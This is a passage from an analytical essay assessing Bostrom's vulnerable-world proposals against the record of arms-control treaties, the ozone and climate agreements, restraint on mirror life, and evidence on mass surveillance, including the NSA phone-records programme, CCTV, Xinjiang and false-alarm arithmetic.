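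Intelligence agencies, rather than inspectors, uncovered A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. In October 2003 a tip from American and British intelligence led to the seizure of centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004, after the network had been trading for more than 15 years, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

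Khan's network sold to governments, and probably only a government could have used what it sold. A centrifuge plant needs a supply of uranium and thousands of delicate machines that spin for months without breaking. Libya had oil money and expert suppliers, but still had no working plant when it gave up its programme. Khan's sales therefore helped states towards a bomb but did not enable a group like Aum Shinrikyo to build one. If the know-how had been the only difficult part, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, one such leak would have been enough for a group like that to succeed.

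### The end of the last US–Russian treaty

The two largest nuclear powers have also limited their own arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Treaties account for some of this reduction. Much of the rest is due to the end of the Cold War, which removed the reason for keeping so many.

New START, the last treaty in the series, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections to check these limits stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but each had to rely more on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance.

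The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for new talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later, its spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

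The unequal size of the arsenals is a major obstacle to a new treaty. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 warheads each and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump wants China in the next treaty, but an equal limit for all three would either permit a huge Chinese build-up or require the other two to scrap most of their weapons. Russia says that a new treaty should also cover Britain and France, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) explains. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In a small sign of movement, the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement in Shenzhen left this condition out.

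### Luck and the absence of nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and scholars disagree about how much luck this took. Those who think it took a lot point to near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing it had a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later said that the captain wanted to fire it and that a colleague, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans doubt this account. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

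*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the think tank Chatham House, lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when somebody nearly used nuclear weapons. Estimating a probability from the list requires judging how near each case came. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all 13 was 25 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 88 per cent. Petrov's case could support an estimate of either 10 or 1 per cent. He could not order a launch, so even if he had believed the alarm, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would have had to believe it too.

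In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war by splitting the path to it into stages. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6 per cent a year. He relied on judgment for the other stages, estimating that a third of such events would lead to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, that 10 to 50 per cent of those crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that 10 to 50 per cent of those uses would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year.

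Over 80 years, Hellman's lower figure gives a 98 per cent chance of avoiding full-scale war and his upper figure gives 67 per cent. The absence of such a war is therefore only weak evidence for choosing between them. It is strong evidence against much higher estimates, since a risk of 5 per cent a year would have left less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller both thought the danger was low, but for incompatible reasons. Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that nuclear weapons keep the peace, because no leader can expect to gain from a war that might destroy his country. He thought their slow spread to more states might even be welcome. Mueller argues in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that the weapons made little difference, because governments that remembered the Second World War had no wish to fight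 another.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, replied that the weapons are handled by large organisations rather than leaders, and that these organisations make mistakes and hide them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes a night during the Cuban crisis when a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

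Waltz's argument is about decisions to use nuclear weapons and Sagan's is about errors, so each can be largely right. Leaders have been very reluctant to use these weapons, even in defeat, as the United States was in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. That reluctance would also have made them slower to believe a false alarm. But it does not eliminate the risk of error, and even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century. Some agreements reduce this kind of risk while demanding little of the parties. In 1963 the two superpowers set up a direct communications link, which helped both of them and gave neither a reason to cheat.

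### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as Russia does now.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

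The Soviet Union blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on tainted meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had at first found this explanation plausible, later led a team that helped to disprove it. The team worked out where the victims had been on the day anthrax leaked from a military plant and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind. By the time the results appeared in 1994, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted that it existed. The Soviet Union, one of the three main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, had breached the treaty for nearly two decades.

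Inspectors might not have caught it much sooner, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures in hours. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. Whichever side was right, a government that could hide a pathogen programme with as many workers as a small city could presumably hide a team of 50.

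### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent organisation in The Hague that employs inspectors. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. The United States finished destroying its share in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Modern armies gave up little, because troops with masks and suits can survive a gas attack and other weapons are usually more effective.

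The chemical weapons treaty is weakest against stocks that states do not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but in April 2017 Syrian government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia used its veto that year to end the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the treaty's members voted by a large majority to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for attacks, which they could do because their rules did not require unanimity. That same year, a former Russian spy was poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced the destruction of its last declared stocks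 months earlier.

The treaty also allows any member to demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has ever done so. Inspection has therefore worked well for large stocks that governments were willing to give up, and poorly for small stocks they wanted to keep. The success with large stocks is still a considerable achievement for most purposes, because stocks of thousands of tonnes can kill far more people than a hidden laboratory.

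### How the ozone treaty worked

The most successful agreement, the Montreal Protocol, dealt with pollution. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the protocol two years later. It first required them to halve their use of CFCs, and within five years they had agreed to end it almost completely.

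Several things made it easier to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. A small number of companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont and its competitors could develop and sell substitutes. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund that has since paid out billions of dollars to help their factories convert.

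The United States, the country whose support mattered most, also stood to gain far more from the Montreal Protocol than it would spend. According to figures in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), American officials expected the protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if no other country had acted.

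The best test of the Montreal Protocol came when emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once used to make insulating foam, rose unexpectedly. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and still leaks from old foam and refrigerators, so its concentration should fall slowly and predictably. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, although countries were reporting almost no production.

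Air samples from remote places such as Hawaii could only suggest that the CFC-11 came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan, and wind models, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019.

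The illegal production of CFC-11 is the clearest case of states detecting and stopping a treaty breach without a world authority, but their success depended largely on luck. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and has almost no natural sources, and the illegal factories happened to be upwind of good monitoring stations. Much of the rest of the world had no stations that could have located them. Six years of cheating also did limited harm to the ozone layer, but that may be far too long to leave a secret stock of a pathogen undetected.

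### Why climate agreements have done less

Governments have been negotiating about climate change since the early 1990s. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was about to miss its target by a wide margin. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990.

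Breaches of climate agreements are fairly easy to see, because analysts can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. The decisive difference from the ozone agreement was the cost of complying. Sunstein cites an estimate that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it benefits of about $12 billion. More recent estimates of climate damage are higher, but the contrast with ozone explains much of how American governments behaved at the time. Fossil fuels also powered almost everything, and for years nobody could sell a cheap substitute.

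Voting rules also affect what international agreements can achieve. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all members, while climate summits require consensus, which contributed to the failure of COP31. The consensus requirement also let a few military powers block binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

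Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down through an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which already had trade measures and a fund. More than 160 countries have joined the amendment, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Governments were thus able to manage a climate problem that involved few producers and had available substitutes.

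Bostrom wrote in 2019 that efforts to cut emissions had achieved little globally. That is still roughly true of total emissions, but the outlook has improved. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments signed the Paris Agreement. Much of the improvement is due to cheap solar panels and batteries. Government subsidies helped to make them cheap, so policy mattered even where treaties had little direct effect. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, clean energy stays expensive, so countries could not cut emissions this way.

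### Mirror life: acting before the technology exists

All these agreements came after somebody had built the weapon or released the pollutant. Nobody has made mirror life, so it is a chance to see whether people can act earlier.

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things mostly use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. It could use fewer of the nutrients around it, but the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and most antibiotics would probably have little effect on it.

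In December 2024, a group of scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. They thought such a bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had previously hoped to make one. ZME Science reported that Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota stopped her own work on mirror cells.

The danger of mirror organisms is uncertain. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report, and that nobody knows how infectious a mirror organism would be or whether anyone could contain it. The only direct way to find out would be to make one. Restraint is justified even without certainty, because a mirror organism offers hardly any benefit beyond the achievement of creating it.

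Official bodies responded quickly to the prospect of mirror life, by the standards of international politics. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" and warned that falling costs could allow more actors to attempt a mirror organism (UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Mirror Life*). UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations under four chairs, one of whom heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

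No country has signed a binding international ban on creating mirror organisms. The firmest rule so far came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for creating them as part of a policy on dangerous biological research. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the government only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that a complete stop would need new legislation. The policy does not generally prohibit purely computational research.

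Much of the remaining disagreement is about which research to restrict. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and doctors already use one built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, recommends separating work on such components from work on anything that can reproduce. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, would be useful for making drugs and would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), some scientists see a self-replicating mirror system as attractive for manufacturing or medicine. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny in stages instead of setting a single red line.

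The early restraint is encouraging, but it has required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell, no army wants one, and nobody has had to close a profitable business. Even near-unanimity among scientists may not hold. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, but the twins had already been born. An article in Think Global Health similarly argues that scientists' self-restraint is not enough, because a determined person would be hard to stop once the technology was available.

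### Comparing the agreements

| Agreement | Who has to comply | Visibility of breaches | Cost of complying | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian arms limits | Two states, with China now a third | Good while inspections lasted | High if the rival cheats | Much smaller arsenals; no limits since February 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Almost every state | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Low for states with a protector, high for some others | Nine nuclear-armed states |
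| Biological weapons ban | Every state with modern microbiology | Very poor | Low for states with nuclear weapons | A vast Soviet breach |
| Chemical weapons ban | Every state with a chemical industry | Good for large stocks, poor for small ones | Low, apart from disposal | Declared stocks gone; later use in Syria |
| Ozone treaty | A small number of producers | Good, after a few years | Low once substitutes existed | CFC production almost ended |
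| Climate agreements | Billions of emitters | Good | High, now falling | Emissions still above 1990; expected warming lower |
| Restraint on mirror life | A few laboratories | Poor | Very low so far | No mirror organism; no binding ban |

An agreement could fail even when breaches were easy to see or when countries had little to lose by complying. Carbon emissions are easy to observe, but they continued to rise. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and should have lost little by giving up biological ones, but it violated the ban. The ozone treaty had few producers, visible breaches and low costs. Nobody can work out how much each feature contributed, because there are only seven cases and the features tend to occur together. This matters for proposals to copy the old treaties. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) takes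 the nuclear and chemical treaties as models for limiting the computing power that developers use to train AI.

The sample is also biased towards easy cases. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states keep most of their treaties partly because those treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. On this view, high compliance is weak evidence that states could keep a demanding agreement. The chemical weapons ban fits their argument well. The early nuclear record also fits, since the Baruch Plan would have required the most of states and never came into force. The ozone treaty fits less neatly, because its trade measures and fund gave countries additional reasons to join.

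None of these agreements had to work perfectly. The world survived a ninth nuclear power, a secret Soviet biological weapons programme and six years of illegal use of CFCs to make foam. If a single secret programme could cause devastation, every government would have to comply. If each of 190 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying for a decade, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 15 per cent.

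## The record of policing and surveillance

Treaties bind governments, but somebody still has to stop a person who could cause a catastrophe alone. Bostrom argues that once mass destruction has become easy, which he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, only near-perfect policing could do this. Secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment can all fail, so he concludes that the remaining option is to watch everybody closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack.

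Whether this would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and how much they look like innocent behaviour. The police have many chances to catch somebody who has to grow bacteria in tanks for months, but almost none to catch somebody who needs only an afternoon and some household objects. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could already cope with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he does not test this against the record of real surveillance.

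### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" takes its name from an 18th-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing when. Everyone wears a tag, and the software that monitors it tracks hand movements and nearby objects. An officer who receives an alert can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view before sending anyone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would record whatever was on the screen.

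The design includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and people and machines monitor the officers. Bostrom also mentions a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymous clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten find it suspicious.

He writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering 8.3 billion people at that price would cost about $1.16 trillion a year, which is slightly under 1 per cent of the present world economy of roughly $120 trillion and less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. When the paper appeared in 2019, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates, slightly above his figure.

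However, the $140 is a condition, not an estimate of what the system would cost. The actual cost would depend heavily on how often the software alerted an officer. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to review an alert and works 1,800 hours a year. If the software raised one alert per person per year, monitoring eight billion people would take about 740,000 officers. One alert per person per week would take 38 million officers. Their pay alone, at $20,000 a year each, would come to about $96 per person monitored.

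Bostrom describes this system without recommending it, and does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He suggests that anyone trying to make the world safer might begin with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and requiring background checks for workers in certain laboratories.

### Collecting everyone's phone records

Several countries have collected information about very large numbers of people, though none has built the Panopticon. From late 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) gathered records of nearly all the calls that certain American phone companies handled. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. If an official had a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then their contacts.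 If each phone had 100 contacts, one search could cover about a million numbers.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The intelligence agencies responded by listing 54 counterterrorism cases in which they said their surveillance had helped. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US agency with access to classified material, examined the 12 cases that involved the phone records.

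*Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, reported that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records were more useful for showing that foreign plots had no American connection and for supplying extra leads about known suspects, though these leads mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. The board's five members backed its conclusions by three to two, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*.

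Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one that left the records with the phone companies. The new programme led to only 15 intelligence reports by 2019, and the FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it already had most of the information in them. Only two reports gave the FBI new information. One led agents to check a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The board attributed the low yield partly to changes in technology. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

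This record is weak evidence of how well the Panopticon would work. The programme was badly suited to finding an unknown person working alone, because analysts needed a suspicious number to start from and phone records show who contacted whom. A camera, however, could film that person assembling a weapon. Still, the record is evidence against the assumption that governments will find more plotters simply by collecting more data about everyone.

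More selective surveillance did better. In a second report in 2014, the same board examined a programme that collected the communications of chosen foreigners outside the United States. It counted about 30 cases in which the programme had provided the first clue to an unknown terrorist or plot. However, the agencies were already interested in the people they targeted, and a lone attacker with no record might never attract their attention.

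### How police discovered real plots

Most of the plots that police have stopped were discovered in more ordinary ways. In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom and colleagues studied 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, some of which succeeded. Members of the public or police officers had noticed something in more than 80 per cent of the plots that failed. Some people reported the plot itself, and others reported suspicious behaviour or documents.

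Peter Bergen and three colleagues at the think tank New America reached a similar conclusion in 2014. They studied 225 people whom they linked to al-Qaeda or groups with a similar ideology, and looked for what had first drawn the authorities' attention to each. Informants, tips from local communities and other traditional methods started most of the investigations. The bulk phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of them.

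Plots that involve several people are easier to discover, because any of them can talk. The Chicago students who wanted to repopulate the world failed when two of their recruits informed on them. Someone working alone avoids this risk, but lone attackers often reveal their plans anyway. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted or planned to act alone, or nearly alone, and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends about their intentions. If a relative or friend had gone to the police in half of those cases, the police would have learned of about a third of the plots.

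That would be an excellent result for ordinary terrorism, but hopeless if one attacker could end civilisation. The most worrying attackers are those who told nobody. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana, posted or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people. The FBI identified him only after newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing, so he might have escaped if he had not sought publication.

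Counts of foiled plots can also make the police look more effective than they are. Some of the plotters were incompetent, and others might never have gone beyond talk without encouragement from an undercover agent. The counts omit plots that were quietly abandoned. They show how police usually discover plots, but not what share of all serious plots they discover.

More information also does not help if nobody acts on it. Japanese police had reasons to suspect Aum Shinrikyo more than five years before it attacked the Tokyo underground.

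### Cameras and people who fear being caught

The evidence for cameras in public places is much better than the evidence for phone surveillance. In 2019 Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas combined 40 years of studies that compared places with cameras to similar places without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent on average in the places with cameras. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras worked better when staff watched the footage live. Cameras had no clear effect on violent crime.

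This pattern makes sense if cameras work mainly by deterrence. A car thief wants to keep the car and stay out of prison, so he has a reason to choose a car park without cameras. A drunk who starts a fight is not thinking about cameras, and a suicide bomber has no reason to fear them. In July 2005, cameras at Luton station filmed the four men who killed 52 people in London later that morning. The footage helped detectives reconstruct the attack, but nobody watching it live could have known that the men's rucksacks contained bombs.

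Camera recordings can prevent a second attack by the same people. Two weeks after the London bombings of 7 July 2005, another group tried to bomb the city's transport system. Their bombs failed to explode properly, and police used camera footage to identify them and arrest them within days. Catching attackers afterwards does not protect against a technology that could be catastrophic the first time it is used.

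The 13 per cent figure is an average over common crimes by people who mostly respond to risk. It therefore doesn't measure how well surveillance would work against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who don't respond to risk. The Panopticon relies on intercepting them, so it would also need software that could recognise preparations and officers who could arrive in time.

### Xinjiang

The closest thing to the Panopticon is in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Police there combine cameras, checkpoints, phone inspections and home visits with a central computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officials use with this system and described it in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity,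 rarely spoke to their neighbours or often avoided using their front door. It also classed common tools such as WhatsApp as suspicious.

According to a leaked government document, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. About ten million people live in the area, so this was roughly one person in 400. Officials sent 15,683 of those flagged to "education and training", the government's term for its detention camps, and placed another 706 under criminal detention. Outside researchers have estimated that the camps held a million people or more. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

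Chinese officials say the region has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016, after several that killed dozens of people. Independent researchers cannot check this freely. Even if it is true, it does not show that the surveillance could pick out attackers. The government locked up so many people that it would probably have caught some attackers by chance, and many other people had good reason to stop doing anything that might attract attention.

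Xinjiang provides better evidence of what mass surveillance costs and how governments use it. The regional government spent about 58 billion yuan on domestic security in 2017, or roughly $350 per resident. That is two and a half times Bostrom's figure, even though residents didn't wear tags. The total includes ordinary policing and many low-paid staff, whom software might replace. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder. A government with such a system can also use it against religion or peaceful opposition, as Xinjiang's did.

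### The arithmetic of rare attackers

A search for a very rare kind of person produces mostly false alarms, even if the system is extremely accurate. Suppose a system watches eight billion people, of whom 8,000 are plotters, based on Bostrom's guess of one in a million. If it detects 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that any system can predict terrorism nearly this well.

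The system catches 7,920 plotters and misses 80. It also flags eight million innocent people, or about a thousand for each plotter it catches, so about 99.9 per cent of the people the police investigated would be innocent. The next table shows how this changes with the rate of false alarms if the system still detects 99 per cent of the plotters.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
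|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 101 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, and the police would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. At 0.1 per cent, they would imprison eight million. The world's prisons now hold about 11.5 million people.

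These figures are for screening each person once. If the system screened everyone every day, with a 0.1 per cent chance of error each time, it would raise eight million false alarms a day and nearly three billion a year.

A second check greatly reduces the number of innocent people under suspicion, but unless it is perfect it will also clear some guilty ones. Suppose officers review everyone the software flags, and clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and 5 per cent of the plotters. About 80,000 innocent people remain under suspicion, or 11 for each plotter caught, but the number of plotters who escape rises from 80 to 476.

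A surveillance system should raise fewer false alarms if it looks for an act instead of an intention. Many innocent people are angry, lonely or interested in explosives, but hardly any assemble a bomb, so a camera that could reliably recognise bomb-making would rarely flag an innocent person. The Panopticon's software is supposed to take this more promising approach by monitoring what people do with their hands. The approach works only if the dangerous act looks unusual, and growing harmful bacteria can look much like growing harmless ones. Developers would also have very few real attacks on which to train the software, and plotters would try to behave in ways the training data didn't cover.

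Reducing false alarms would not help the system catch the 80 plotters it misses. If each of them destroyed a city and killed a million people, 80 million would die, roughly as many as in the Second World War but far fewer than Bostrom's threshold of about 1.2 billion. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single missed plotter could exceed that threshold. To have an even chance of stopping all 8,000 plotters, the system would need a 99.991 per cent chance of detecting each one. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, it could miss only about one in 800,000.

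The number 8,000 is also a guess, and most of those people would never learn to use a weapon that needed real skill. If a technology is difficult, the police can concentrate on the people and places that have the means to use it. Watching 180,000 genetics researchers with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce 180 false alarms, which a small team could investigate properly. This option disappears as the technology gets easier and almost everyone has the means. Narrow surveillance is therefore most practical against dangers that already have other barriers, and there is a case for watching everyone only when those barriers have gone.

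### Governments as the greater danger

A government able to stop every plotter could use the same powers to stop all its opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who think everything they say is recorded may also become more cautious and conventional.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst case, a lasting totalitarian world government, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that past totalitarian governments weakened partly because their founders died and less committed successors took over, and partly because people could see that life was better in freer countries. Better surveillance would help a regime identify disloyal officials before they rose to power, and a world government would have no freer neighbours. Caplan's informed guess was a 5 per cent chance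 that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Such a regime could do as much lasting harm as many of the disasters that surveillance is meant to prevent.

Critics of the Panopticon also point out that governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. Other scholars think some of his figures are much too high. Even a quarter of his total would be about 42 million, whereas terrorists killed roughly 44,000 people in 2014, the worst year on record. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, so within that one country the share killed exceeded Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold.

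The critics add that a world government would have reasons to create the dangers it was supposed to prevent. To keep control, it would want better weapons than anyone else, so it might search for destructive inventions while banning others from doing so. It might also suppress harmless technologies that could make a rival group rich, including some that would have protected people from the next disaster.

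Past deaths would be a poor guide if a new technology let one person kill a billion, but such a technology may never exist, while governments have committed mass killings many times. Bostrom himself considers rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. He notes that the risk of rebellion and economic collapse usually makes this a bad strategy, but that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He thinks the same technologies would probably weaken the motive too, since a ruler with total control and enormous wealth would have little to gain from mass killing. This offers little reassurance about a ruler who kills out of hatred.

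Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry are more concerned with how people would come to accept such a system. Security scholars have long observed that leaders who describe something as a threat to survival can justify emergency measures that people would otherwise resist. In *Existential Security* (2023), Hobson and Corry argue that talk of protecting all of humanity could have this effect worldwide, and so help to concentrate power.

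The objection is especially strong for black-ball technologies, because the government might have to keep the details secret, as it would with easy nukes. The public would then have no way to tell an honest warning from a pretext. Any particular threat could still be real, though, and people need some way to talk about real threats.

Surveillance can also make policing harder. Police depend heavily on tips, and people who fear the authorities may stop talking to them. Ćirković goes further and argues that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world.

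### Shared keys and a system on standby

Bostrom suggests that engineers could limit abuse by dividing control of the system. Several independent bodies would have to approve its use, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He calls this "structured transparency".

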